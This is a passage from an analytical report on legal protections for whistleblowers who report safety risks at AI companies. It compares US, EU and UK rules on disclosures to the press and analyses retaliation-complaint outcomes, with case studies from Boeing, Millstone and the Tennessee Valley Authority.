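Campaigners want someone other than the worker to enforce the law. Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, introduced a bill in 2022 to create an Office of the Whistleblower that could set standards, investigate and penalise employers. Protect, a British whistleblowing charity, wants employers to have a legal duty to investigate concerns. Neither proposal appears to have become law by December 2026. A new office could take reports that no existing regulator covers, but it would still need AI specialists to judge them. A duty to investigate would help less when the company already knows about the danger.

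The UK government has made narrower changes. The Employment Rights Act 2025 amended the law to expressly list sexual harassment as something workers can report, effective April 2026. The act also extends the deadline for most tribunal claims from three months to six once that provision takes effect, but keeps the seven-day limit for interim relief. In November 2025, the tax authority began offering informants a share of the money it recovers from serious tax avoidance and evasion. Workers who want to report a dangerous AI model still have no obvious regulator to contact.

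## Protection for going to the press

A worker who finds no regulator to contact may turn to a journalist. In the United States, a private employer can usually dismiss her for doing so, while European laws protect her if she meets certain conditions.

Most American whistleblower statutes list the people a worker may report to, usually regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress and her own managers. The lists leave out journalists because legislators mainly wanted information to reach people with the authority to act on it, and a reporter cannot order a recall or demand a company's files.

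### Tides v. Boeing

Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann became auditors at Boeing in January 2007, in a group that tested the computer controls behind the company's financial reports. Sarbanes-Oxley requires public companies to assess these controls every year. Both men complained to managers that they felt pressure to rate the controls as effective, and that outside contractors were both helping to design the controls and auditing them. They also believed that unauthorised users could alter the ratings in Boeing's audit software.

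In April, Andrea James of the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* left messages for both men. Neither replied immediately, because they hoped to resolve their concerns inside the company. In late May she went to Neumann's home, and he described the pressure and the dispute over contractors. When she asked for examples of serious unreported deficiencies, he said he knew of none. He later sent her the text of a manager's email reminding staff not to release information to the media without approval. Tides contacted her in July, after a performance review he considered unfair, and forwarded internal documents and emails that recorded his complaints.

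The newspaper reported on 17 July that Boeing had failed for three years to prove it could protect its computer systems from manipulation, theft and fraud. Boeing had already begun to suspect leaks, and it found the two men by monitoring their work computers and email accounts. Both admitted talking to James, and a review board voted unanimously to dismiss them.

Employers usually deny that they dismissed a worker for making a report. Boeing, however, openly cited the men's contact with the newspaper in their dismissal letters, saying that they had released company information without approval and damaged its reputation. Boeing had no need to hide this motive if the law did not protect that contact.

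The auditors argued that Sarbanes-Oxley protects workers who "cause information to be provided" to federal agencies or Congress, and that workers can do this through a newspaper article. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected the argument in May 2011. In *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company*, Judge Silverman (2011) reasoned that almost anyone who hears information might pass it to an official, so the auditors' reading would make the law's list of recipients pointless. He contrasted Sarbanes-Oxley with the Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects federal employees who make "any disclosure" of certain wrongdoing or dangers, unless a law or a national security order forbids it.

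Whistleblower Network News' *Ninth Circuit denies protection for going to the media* (2011) called the ruling a major setback and reported that media contact could "never" be protected under Sarbanes-Oxley. That slightly overstates the ruling. The judges declined to consider another part of the section, which covers help with legal proceedings, because the auditors had not relied on it. Lawyers for employers welcomed the ruling, and Keating and Green, in *SOX Protection Does Not Extend to Media Leaks, Ninth Circuit Rules*, presented it as a check on improper ways of disclosing alleged fraud.

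Neither California's SB 53 nor the U.S. Senate bill on AI whistleblowers, S. 1792, names the press as a recipient. The auditors' argument would be even weaker under S. 1792, because the bill protects "providing information" to officials but omits the phrase about causing others to provide it. The bill also protects "initiating" an official investigation. A worker might claim that her press interview did this, but a court that followed *Tides* would probably reject the claim.

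Government employees have more freedom to talk to the press than private employees do. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that his agency planned to take marshals off overnight flights. The agency dismissed him, but in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) the Supreme Court ruled that the Whistleblower Protection Act could cover him because a regulation, not a statute, had forbidden the disclosure. An engineer who tests AI models for a federal agency might therefore be safer talking to a reporter than one who works for the developer. She would still have to leave out the developer's trade secrets, which a federal statute forbids her to disclose.

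### American exceptions

Nuclear and environmental statutes protect workers who prompt an enforcement proceeding, and the US Department of Labor has long accepted that a worker can do this through a journalist. Its *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* summarises the decisions. In *Wedderspoon v. City of Cedar Rapids* (1980), a water pollution worker told an activist friend about a discharge of sludge. The friend tipped off a reporter, who interviewed the worker and wrote an article, and state officials then investigated. The city suspended the worker for five days without pay. The department protected him because his interview had led to the investigation.

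Later decisions went further. In 1994, the department protected a nuclear worker who gave a reporter documents about safety at his plant. In *Diaz-Robainas v. Florida Power & Light* (1996), it protected a worker who had only threatened to go to the press. A judge had found that he raised safety issues to intimidate managers into improving his performance rating, but the department considered his motives irrelevant as long as he reasonably believed that the company was breaking the law. In its *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Energy Reorganization Act (ERA) Whistleblower Protection Provision*, OSHA tells investigators that the law protects giving the news media information about nuclear hazards if doing so could lead to a federal investigation.

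What the worker tells the press must still concern a subject the statute covers. The department denied protection to an aircraft company worker who had contacted the media about something other than an environmental concern.

OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Occupational Safety and Health Act* applies similar reasoning to section 11(c) of the workplace safety law, citing a 1982 ruling by a federal court in Kansas. That reasoning could protect a robotics worker who told a newspaper about a danger to staff, but not the hypothetical engineer, whose concern is for the public. She would have a better claim if she told a reporter that her company's data centre was running gas turbines without a required air pollution permit.

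These exceptions are open to challenge because they rest mainly on the Labor Department's decisions, and since 2024 federal courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute. A company could argue that *Tides* rejected nearly the same theory, that going to the press is protected because it can cause officials to receive the information. The worker would answer that the older statutes protect workers who cause a proceeding, without requiring them to report to a listed recipient.

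The National Labor Relations Act also protects most private-sector employees, with or without a union, when they act together over pay or working conditions, including by talking to the press. In *DirecTV v. NLRB* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld protection for satellite technicians who had gone on television to criticise a pay rule. But in *NLRB v. Local 1229* (1953), the Supreme Court allowed a television station to dismiss technicians who had handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes but did not mention their labour dispute.

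If the engineer alone tells a reporter that a model is dangerous, her position resembles that of the technicians who lost. If she and two colleagues instead describe 16-hour shifts before a launch and explain that exhausted testers skipped a test, their complaint concerns their own working conditions and includes the danger to the public. The act would probably protect them, unless they were managers or supervisors.

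The First Amendment rarely helps, because it restricts the government rather than private employers. A court could stop a state from jailing an engineer for giving an interview but still let her company fire her for it. Connecticut is unusual in extending free-speech protection to private-sector employees by statute, provided that their speech does not substantially interfere with their work or working relationships.

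Most states also have shield laws, which let journalists refuse to reveal confidential sources in court without being punished. These laws do not stop a company from searching its own email for the source, as Boeing did, or from dismissing her once it finds her.

### When European law protects a public disclosure

Article 15 of the European Union's whistleblower directive protects a public disclosure in two main situations. In the first, the worker has already reported to a public authority, and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time limit. Suppose the engineer in Dublin reports the skipped test to the AI Office on 1 March 2027. She can go to a newspaper if the office has taken no appropriate action by 1 June, or by 1 September in justified cases. The time limit does not start when she complains to her manager. If he tells her to drop the matter, she normally still has to report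 to an authority before going to the press.

She may also have trouble knowing whether the authority has acted appropriately. For example, a promise to "request further information" could lead to a serious investigation or to no further action.

The second situation lets her go to the press immediately. She needs reasonable grounds to believe either that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or achieve little, for example because the authority is colluding with the company. The directive's examples of danger include a risk of irreversible damage. If her company planned to publish an untested model's weights next week, she could argue that nobody could recall the copies. Her argument would be weaker if the company planned a limited trial that it could switch off.

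British law makes it easier to go to the press after reporting to an employer. Section 43G of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* can protect a worker who has already given her employer substantially the same information, and it sets no waiting period. It can also protect a worker who reasonably expects her employer to punish her for reporting to it or to a regulator on the official list. If no listed regulator covers the problem, it is enough that she reasonably believes her employer would probably hide or destroy the evidence.

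In each case she must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, and she must not act for personal gain, so she would lose protection if she sold the story. The disclosure must also be reasonable in all the circumstances. A tribunal considers who received it, how serious the problem is, whether it is likely to continue, what the employer did about the earlier report and whether the disclosure breached the employer's duty of confidentiality to someone else, such as a customer.

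If the engineer worked in London, her conversation with her manager would count as the earlier report that the law requires. If she called a reporter that evening, a tribunal might think she should have given the company more time, but she would have a much better case if she waited a month and the launch was two days away. Britain has no regulator for frontier AI, which could help her because the company could not easily argue that she should have gone to one.

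Section 43H covers "exceptionally serious" failures and requires no earlier report. Skipping a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen might qualify. But the section's wording does not clearly protect a worker who reasonably but wrongly believes a failure is exceptionally serious, so section 43G is safer if the worker has time to use it.

### Halet v. Luxembourg

Workers can also rely on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression in 46 countries, including Britain and every EU member. It binds governments, but national courts must take it into account when they judge disputes with private employers.

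Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, gave the press confidential documents about favourable tax arrangements for the firm's multinational clients (JD Supra, *Whistleblowers and confidentiality*). A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000, and he had to pay PwC a symbolic €1 in damages. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against him in 2021, but its Grand Chamber, a larger panel that can reconsider important cases, reversed that result in 2023 by twelve votes to five (Voorhoof 2023, *Case Law, Strasbourg, Halet v Luxembourg*).

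The European Court of Human Rights weighs six factors: the channel the worker used, the public interest in the information, its authenticity, the worker's good faith, the damage to the employer and the severity of the punishment (Yurttaguel, 2024). In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the judges faulted the national courts for interpreting the public interest too narrowly and counting only the harm to PwC. They also considered the theft of data, the breach of professional secrecy and the harm to clients, and still found that the public interest outweighed them all.

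The tax arrangements that Halet exposed were legal, so the judgment could help the engineer even if the skipped test broke no law. Her warning to her manager would count in her favour, as would accurate documents. Giving a reporter one email that proved the company had skipped the test would do less damage than handing over the model's full test results. But the outcome of a balancing test is hard to predict, and the final judgment in Halet's case came more than ten years after his first leak.

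### Should the law protect public disclosures?

Hilton and colleagues asked AI companies to tolerate public disclosures of risks as a last resort. The case is particularly strong where no regulator has authority over the danger, because a law that protects only reports to officials leaves the worker with nobody useful to tell. Publicity can also make officials act, as it did in Cedar Rapids, and it can change a company's behaviour directly. OpenAI dropped its harshest exit terms within weeks of the first news reports on them.

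Companies reply that publication is hard to undo. A regulator can read a trade secret and keep it confidential, but the secret loses its value once a newspaper prints it. A detailed account of how to steal a model or make it help with a weapon could also reach people who would use it. Responsible reporters would leave out such details, but they may lack the expertise to recognise them.

Going to the press can also harm innocent people. Suppose a worker reports that a safety test was skipped, but another team had run it under a different name. A regulator could discover this and close the case quietly, and the EU directive requires authorities to protect the identity of the accused while they investigate. A newspaper might name the manager responsible for the test before the mistake is discovered. Libel law gives editors a reason to check, but a correction may not repair the manager's reputation.

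These risks justify limiting what a worker can reveal and when, but not excluding the press altogether. A law can require workers to try a regulator first and still allow for emergencies, as the European rules do. The American lists are clearer, though. A worker can read one and see that it omits journalists, whereas an engineer in London has to guess what a tribunal will later consider reasonable.

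### Regulator first or reporter first

Suppose the engineer works in San Francisco, and her company skipped a test it had promised in its safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. She reports the violation to the California Attorney General on 1 March, and the company dismisses her on 15 March. State law protects her report and presumes that the dismissal was retaliation. Federal trade-secret immunity can also cover documents she gave the Attorney General in confidence.

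If a worker complains to her manager and then goes to a reporter instead of a regulator, the company can dismiss her and openly cite a lawful reason, the breach of her confidentiality agreement. Her internal complaint may still be a protected disclosure, but a written media policy, her emails to the reporter and a record of dismissing other people who leaked could help the company prove that it would have fired her even if she had never complained. The company could also sue her over any documents she leaked.

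A worker who reports to the Attorney General and calls a reporter a week later would still be protected for the report, but not for the interview. In Dublin, the interview could also be a protected disclosure if she had first reported to the AI Office and it had failed to act in time.

The safer order means waiting three to six months while the public uses a dangerous model, whereas a reporter might publish within days. An American worker who cannot wait could contact a regulator and a reporter on the same day, but only her report to the regulator is likely to be protected. She could reduce the risk by using her own phone and giving the reporter no company documents. Frances Haugen was in contact with a reporter while she still worked at Facebook, but she had left by the time the newspaper published its stories, so Facebook could not fire her over them.

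## How retaliation complaints end

A worker who reports to the right official and still loses her job can file a retaliation complaint, but most complaints to OSHA end without a settlement or a ruling in the worker's favour. The agency received 14,125 complaints in fiscal year 2025, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. It docketed 3,352 cases, meaning it opened formal investigations. Some of the other complaints came from people who had contacted the wrong agency, and a revised online form now redirects such people.

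In May 2026, the latest figures on OSHA's data page were still from fiscal year 2023, when the agency docketed 3,243 new cases, 106 of them under Sarbanes-Oxley. OSHA's tables show how cases ended in fiscal years 2018 through 2023.

| Outcome | All laws, 2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley, 2023 | All laws, 2018–2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit finding | 23 | 2 | 203 | 9 |
| Settled through OSHA | 509 | 4 | 2,315 | 32 |
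| Settled separately | 359 | 13 | 2,255 | 124 |
| Dismissed | 2,154 | 73 | 10,808 | 466 |
| Withdrawn | 562 | 10 | 3,097 | 83 |
| Moved to federal court | 42 | 12 | 325 | 89 |
| Total | 3,649 | 114 | 19,003 | 803 |

The same six years of cases support a success rate of 1% or 30%, depending on how one counts.

| Successes | Cases counted | All laws | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit findings | All | 1.1% | 1.1% |
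| Merit findings | Merit findings and dismissals | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Merit findings and settlements | All | 25.1% | 20.5% |
| Merit findings and settlements | All except withdrawn cases | 30.0% | 22.9% |

Settlements account for most of the difference. OSHA and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) both count them as positive outcomes. GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) lists 891 positive outcomes for 2023, of which 868 were settlements. Employers seldom pay without a reason, so leaving settlements out would be misleading. But the tables give no amounts, and a company may pay a few thousand dollars to avoid a larger legal bill. The 25% is therefore closer to the share of workers who got something than to the share who recovered what they had lost.

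Withdrawn cases are harder to classify. One worker may have found a better job and lost interest, while another may have run out of money or learned that she had filed too late. Leaving out all withdrawn cases means assuming that they would have ended like the rest, which seems optimistic.

Cases that move to federal court make up 11% of outcomes under Sarbanes-Oxley, compared with about 1% under the other laws. Workers with lawyers and large claims are presumably the most likely to go to court, so OSHA's figures, especially for Sarbanes-Oxley, may leave out some of the strongest cases.

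All these rates also exclude complaints that OSHA never docketed. If a quarter of the cases docketed in 2025 end well for the worker, that would be about 6% of all the complaints the agency received that year.

### Early Sarbanes-Oxley cases

In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly examined how the first workers to use Sarbanes-Oxley fared. According to The D&O Diary, his sample contained the 470 cases workers filed with OSHA between August 2002 and July 2005, and all 236 administrative appeals filed by June 2006.

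OSHA decided 361 of the 470 cases and ruled for workers in 13, or 3.6%. Workers won 6.5% of their appeals to Labor Department judges. Accounting Today's *SOX whistleblowers open to retaliation* reports that the department's review board had never ruled for a worker and had overturned three of the six decisions workers had won from judges.

Many workers lost because officials interpreted the law's limits strictly. A worker with good evidence of retaliation could still lose if she had missed the filing deadline, then 90 days, or had reported something other than the kinds of fraud the law lists. Even among cases that fell within those limits and were decided on why the employer had acted, employers won almost 90% of the time at OSHA, according to Compliance Week. Moberly concluded that the agency was not properly applying the burden of proof, which is supposed to favour workers. That may be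 right, but a high loss rate alone does not prove it, because the workers may have had little evidence that their reports contributed to the employer's decision.

Moberly's later article, *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions*, recalls that academics and advocates had highly praised the law because it appeared to offer the broadest protection then available to private-sector whistleblowers. But the Center for Public Integrity's *Federal bureaucracy dismisses most Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower claims* reports that by June 2010 the Labor Department had upheld 25 claims and dismissed 1,066, which is a success rate of 2.3%.

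The current figure comparable to the earlier ones is 1.9%, because Moberly's 3.6% also excluded cases that ended without a decision. Today's 20.5% is much higher because it includes settlements, so comparing it with his figure would wrongly suggest a great improvement. Nine merit findings in six years are too few to show that workers' chances have fallen. They don't suggest a rise either, although Congress doubled the filing deadline in 2010 and made clear that the law covers subsidiaries.

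### Slow and incomplete investigations

Some workers may lose because nobody investigates their complaints properly. The Labor Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) has repeatedly found this problem at OSHA. In 2010 it estimated that 80% of investigations under three laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley, had missed at least one essential step, such as interviewing a witness. The OIG's *OSHA Needs to Continue to Strengthen Its Whistleblower Protection Programs* (2015) reported a large improvement, with investigators missing an essential step in 24 of 132 sampled complaints (18%). But they had failed to identify or contact witnesses in seven of the 33 cases where this was necessary, and 72% of investigations had run past their legal deadlines.

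A later audit covered the region that includes California, where many technology companies are based. It began after a former OSHA investigator alleged that the regional office was failing to protect workers. Department of Labor OIG's *Region IX Whistleblower Protection Program Complaints Were Not Complete or Timely* (2020) found at least one error in 72 of 75 cases. It also found that 88% had missed their deadlines, by an average of 634 days. Investigators in the region had about twice the national average caseload.

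The error rate was probably not as bad as it sounds. The former investigator had chosen 15 of the 75 cases, although the rate was almost as high among the other 60, which the auditors picked at random. The most common error, found in 54 cases, was a missing or inadequate review by a supervisor, which may not have changed the result. The failure to identify or contact witnesses in 40 cases is more worrying, because a dismissed worker often depends on former colleagues to show what her manager said. The auditors could not tell how many decisions would have been different, because nobody knew what the missing witnesses would have said. They found no evidence that OSHA had favoured employers or pressed investigators to close cases.

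Both audits also found that OSHA sometimes failed to tell other agencies about violations that workers had reported. OSHA's whistleblower investigators examine only the retaliation, so if nobody passes on the original warning, a worker could win her case while the danger she reported remains.

OSHA took an average of 238 days to close an investigation according to the 2015 audit, and 279 days in early 2020, as Law360's *Key OSHA Virus Whistleblower Insights From Watchdog Audit* reports. OSHA had 100 investigators in 2014 and 76 at the end of 2018, according to the employers' law firm Ogletree Deakins. It docketed 3,007 cases in 2018, or about 40 per investigator.

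In 2025, OSHA formed special teams to work through its oldest cases, and the average age of a pending investigation fell from more than 180 days to 151. That average covers only the time cases have been open so far, not the full wait for a decision. If every investigation took 300 days and new ones arrived steadily, the average pending case would be 150 days old.

OSHA's whistleblower programme, which handles these cases, shrank from the equivalent of 145 full-time employees in 2023 to 114 in 2026. The agency's budget document gives the 2025 figure as 114 in one place and 141 in another, so it is unclear when most of the fall happened. OSHA planned to complete 2,574 cases in fiscal year 2026, about a fifth fewer than the year before. If it docketed as many new cases as in 2025, nearly 800 more would have been waiting at the end of the year.

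The administration's proposal for 2027 would move 24 of the 25 whistleblower laws that OSHA enforces, including Sarbanes-Oxley, to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department. OSHA would keep only section 11(c), the workplace safety law, and 76 staff. OSHA argues that the other laws, which produce about 30% of complaints, have slowed its safety cases. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* notes that some complaints involve more than one law. A robotics engineer fired after warning that a machine could injure staff and that the company had misled shareholders might then have to deal with both offices.

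### British tribunals and the value of a lawyer

Success rates in British employment tribunals should be read with the same caution, because the share of claims that succeed at a hearing leaves out workers who accepted money earlier. A worker normally has to contact Acas, the public conciliation service, before she can bring a claim, and many disputes settle there or later, before a hearing.

A lawyer can help a worker meet the seven-day deadline for interim relief, or show that a complaint to her manager contained enough facts to count as a disclosure. But comparing workers who have lawyers with those who don't can exaggerate the benefit, because lawyers tend to choose strong cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lawyers accept claims that would succeed 30% of the time without them, and turn down claims that succeed 10% of the time. If a lawyer raises the chance of winning by ten percentage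 points, represented workers will win 40% of their cases and the others 10%, a gap three times the lawyers' real effect.

A British worker who hires a lawyer and wins can also end up with little money, because tribunals rarely order the losing side to pay the winner's legal costs. A worker who spends £50,000 on legal costs and wins £60,000 usually keeps only £10,000.

### What the engineer's claim is worth

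Two years after her dismissal, the hypothetical engineer described earlier has lost $225,000 in salary. If the share price has not changed, she has also lost $1 million in shares.

Suppose Sarbanes-Oxley or a similar law covers a worker's report, and she has a 25% chance of recovering anything, roughly the share of OSHA cases that end in a settlement or merit finding. If she recovers anything, she gets half of what she lost, because she will probably have settled. The money arrives after two years, and she values it 5% less for each year of waiting. She pays $50,000 in legal fees whatever happens. All of these numbers except the 25% are invented.

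Half of her $1.225 million loss is $612,500, and a 25% chance of that is worth about $153,000. The two-year wait reduces it to about $139,000, and legal fees reduce it to $89,000. On average, she would recover about 7% of her loss. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Expected recovery |
|---|---|
| None | $89,000 |
| Four-year wait instead of two | $76,000 |
| Legal fees of $100,000 instead of $50,000 | $39,000 |
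| 12.5% chance of recovery instead of 25% | $19,000 |
| Lost shares do not count | −$24,000 |

This calculation depends most on whether her shares count. If they do, she needs only a 9% chance of success to cover her legal fees, compared with 49% if they don't. Delay matters least, but only on the assumption that she can afford to wait. A worker whose savings run out after six months may have to accept a poor settlement, and one on an H-1B visa may already have left the country.

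Many American lawyers take a percentage of the recovery instead of charging fees as they go. A lawyer who took a third could expect about $46,000 from her case if the recovery included the shares, but less than $9,000 if it did not, which would be too little for months of work. Junior testers and contractors without equity may therefore struggle to find a lawyer even when their evidence is good. Specialists told GAO that fear of a costly legal battle may stop workers from pursuing a claim.

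The company's expected payment to her is about $153,000, plus its own lawyers' fees, while dismissing her lets it keep $1 million in shares. It may have to offer her replacement a similar grant, and it could lose customers over a public lawsuit. But an executive who cared only about these sums would have little reason to keep her.

### What a low win rate can hide

A low success rate would be less troubling if most complaints were weak. Filing with OSHA is free and requires no lawyer, so some people will complain after a dismissal unrelated to any report. Lawyers for employers told the Center for Public Integrity that weak complaints explained the early Sarbanes-Oxley results. They had an interest in saying so, but they were probably right about many cases.

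Strong claims also tend to settle because employers expect to lose them, which removes them from any count of merit findings. But settlements alone are unlikely to explain a rate as low as 2%, since workers also have reason to drop weak claims, which should leave OSHA with a good number of close cases. And the agency needs only reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, a lower standard than a court would apply. Either many hopeless claims remain or OSHA is missing some good ones. The audits make the second explanation plausible, since investigators can miss evidence when they don't contact witnesses.

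A complaint can also continue after OSHA dismisses it. OSHA's tables presumably list Attaullah Baig's initial complaint against Meta as a dismissal, but a federal court has since allowed his claim to proceed. To calculate the final success rate, a researcher would have to follow each worker's case through the Labor Department's judges and the courts.

The tables also omit reprisals that employers considered and then abandoned. Suppose 120 employers each want to fire a worker for reporting a danger, and the law deters 80 of them. The other 40 go ahead. Ten settle, OSHA rules against one, and it dismisses the complaints against the other 29. Workers have won one of the 30 decided cases, or about 3%, although the law has saved 80 jobs.

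Now suppose the law deters no one and all 120 employers retaliate. Thirty settle, OSHA rules against three, and it dismisses the other 87 complaints. The success rate is again about 3%. To find out which scenario is closer to reality, a researcher would have to compare how employers treat workers covered by a law with how they treat similar workers who are not covered.

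## Nuclear power, aviation and the Titan submersible

If a US nuclear plant punishes a worker for reporting a danger, the worker can bring a claim against the plant, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and regulates civilian reactors, can separately fine it. Aviation has a similar regulator, but the company that built the Titan submersible operated largely outside any regulator's authority.

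### The nuclear worker's claim and the regulator's

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act lets nuclear workers file a complaint with OSHA within 180 days if they face retaliation for reporting safety concerns. It covers employees of reactor owners, licence applicants and their contractors. If the Labor Department has not issued a final decision within a year, the worker can go to federal court. The burden of proof is essentially the same as in AIR21, the aviation law. A worker who wins can get her job back, lost pay and compensation.

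An NRC regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids the same retaliation and lets the commission fine the company, or suspend or revoke its licence. It also bars agreements that would discourage workers from taking safety concerns to the NRC. The commission can act even if the worker never files a claim, but it cannot reinstate her, and she gets none of the fine.

The regulator's case still depends partly on the worker. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 explains that the agency offers both sides mediation before it investigates and drops the retaliation case if they settle. A settlement probably suits the worker, who gets paid sooner, but her colleagues may never learn whether their managers did anything wrong.

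### Millstone

In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, found that the company was moving all the hot fuel from its Millstone 1 reactor in Connecticut into a storage pool at each refuelling. The safety analysis behind the reactor's licence assumed that only about a third would normally go there. Galatis said that managers resisted his warnings and that he faced harassment. He eventually went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), where some staff had known about the practice for years. *Time* magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996, and by the end of that month all three Millstone reactors were shut down.

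The NRC would not let the Millstone reactors restart until Northeast Utilities had dealt with its technical problems and its treatment of workers. In October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to write a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and to pay an independent group to oversee the plan. Millstone 3 restarted in 1998 and Millstone 2 in 1999, but Millstone 1 never did.

The NRC had already fined Northeast Utilities $100,000 in 1993 over its treatment of another engineer, Paul Blanch, but the fine evidently had not solved the problem. An idle reactor can cost its owner more than that every day, so the commission's power over the licence gave the company a much stronger reason to change.

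In a May 1996 policy statement, the NRC asked every licensee to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", in which workers feel free to raise concerns and managers review them promptly. The commission had begun reviewing its whistleblower protections before the *Time* story, so Millstone was not the policy's only cause. The policy is an expectation and not a binding rule, so a plant where workers are afraid to speak has not necessarily violated anything, although punishing a worker for raising concerns violates 10 CFR 50.7.

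### Recent nuclear complaints

The NRC received 261 allegations of all kinds in 2024, and retaliation was the most common concern. The agency first checks whether the worker's account, if true, would reasonably suggest retaliation, and only 41% of the retaliation concerns about reactors passed this test. By 30 April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the retaliation concerns raised in 2024.

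Most of the cases that warranted investigation were still open, so the zero is less damning than it looks. Of the cases that had passed the initial test, 26% had closed, and the worker had withdrawn in 83% of those. The number of cases is probably small. If there were 23, for example, six would have closed and the worker would have withdrawn in five. The agency offered mediation 18 times in 2024, and both sides accepted eight times. Only one of the cases mediated that year had settled by mid-April 2025, and it came from an earlier allegation. Historically, about half of mediated cases have settled.

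The NRC's investigators are faster than OSHA's. According to the NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report* for fiscal year 2025, they opened 23 retaliation investigations that year, up from ten in 2022, and closed 25. Every investigation they closed that year, on any subject, took 12 months or less. The office does not publish how many of the 25 it substantiated, so outsiders cannot compare its success rate with OSHA's.

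A regulator can find that managers discourage safety reports even when it does not substantiate a retaliation claim, as happened at the Saint Lucie nuclear plant in Florida. Allegations from people who worked there rose from four in 2023 to 20 in 2024. Six of the concerns were about retaliation, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed all six as unsubstantiated. But a specialist NRC team also interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and concluded that senior managers' behaviour had created a "chilled" environment in which most operators would not take nuclear safety concerns to their own managers.

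Investigators deciding a retaliation case have to work out why a manager acted against one person. At Saint Lucie, the team only had to ask operators what they would do, and neither its review nor the follow-up depended on a worker winning a case. Inspectors returned twice to check on the plant's response, and in March 2025 they found no new problems.

### The fine against the Tennessee Valley Authority

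In August 2020 the NRC fined the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, $606,942. According to NRC (2020), TVA had acted against two employees after they raised concerns about a chilled work environment. The NRC also banned a senior executive from NRC-licensed work for five years. Insurance Journal (2020) identifies him as Joseph Shea, a vice president who the NRC said played a significant role in dismissing Beth Wetzel, a nuclear engineer.

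The fine was large by the NRC's standards. According to Edwin Lyman, a nuclear industry critic cited by Utility Dive, proposed penalties for all violations at all NRC-licensed facilities averaged just over $200,000 a year from 2014 to 2018. But TVA had revenue of about $10 billion a year, so the fine equalled roughly half an hour's revenue.

TVA denied all four alleged violations. It argued that a review board had approved Wetzel's departure for legitimate reasons, and that managers had put the other employee on paid leave because an internal investigation found he had broken company policies.

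In November 2021, three NRC administrative judges granted TVA summary disposition, throwing out three of the violations and part of the fourth without a full hearing (NRC, *Memorandum and Order*, 2021). The agency's staff then withdrew the rest of the fourth violation and the whole penalty (NRC, *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action*).

The outcome shows that a specialist regulator with its own investigators can fail to sustain a retaliation case. It does not establish that TVA treated the two workers fairly, since no judge heard all the evidence. The NRC had done somewhat better in an earlier case against TVA. Its *Memorandum and Order* (2004) reports that a divided board found that TVA had retaliated against an employee, Gary Fiser, but cut the $110,000 penalty by 60%.

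The NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received* (2026) lists up to five allegations a year at Sequoyah and up to four at Watts Bar, both TVA plants, which are some of the highest yearly counts since 2022. These allegations passed the initial test but are not findings of discrimination, and counts this small can easily vary by chance.

### Who is protected in aviation

When Congress passed AIR21 in 2000, the law covered employees of airlines and their contractors. To be covered, a factory worker at an aircraft manufacturer had to argue that her employer was an airline's contractor. In December 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had killed 346 people, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which explicitly extended AIR21 to manufacturers and their suppliers.

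A worker can report a suspected violation of federal aviation safety rules to her employer or to the government. OSHA investigates any retaliation, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, investigates the safety concern and can fine the company. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, AIR21 does not let a worker move a delayed case to federal court.

CNN reported that the FAA had received 126 whistleblower reports about Boeing in the first months of 2024, compared with 11 in all of 2023. A panel had blown off an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight that January, and the publicity probably encouraged workers to report problems they had already noticed. The increase does not necessarily mean that Boeing's aircraft became more dangerous or that retaliation became more common.

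### Confidential reports to NASA

Aviation also has a way to report hazards that avoids retaliation claims. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood a landing clearance. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

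The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA, which cannot punish them, took over the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and other identifying details, looks for patterns and sends out warnings. It now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

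To encourage reporting, the FAA will generally not fine a pilot or suspend her licence for unintentionally breaking a rule if she reports it to NASA within ten days and has a clean recent record, and if the incident was not a crime or an accident.

NASA's aviation safety reporting system works best for honest mistakes, such as a misread altitude. It would do less for an engineer whose managers had deliberately skipped a test, because NASA does not investigate companies and the system's immunity covers FAA penalties, not dismissal. Her only protection from her employer would be the removal of her name from the report.

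### Barnett, Salehpour and Boeing

John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina, alleged that workers left sharp metal shavings near flight-control wiring and that the factory lost track of defective parts. An FAA review in 2017 supported the allegation about defective parts. Barnett filed an AIR21 complaint in January 2017, alleging that Boeing had undermined his career because of his reports, and retired a few weeks later. Boeing denied retaliating and said that it had reviewed his concerns.

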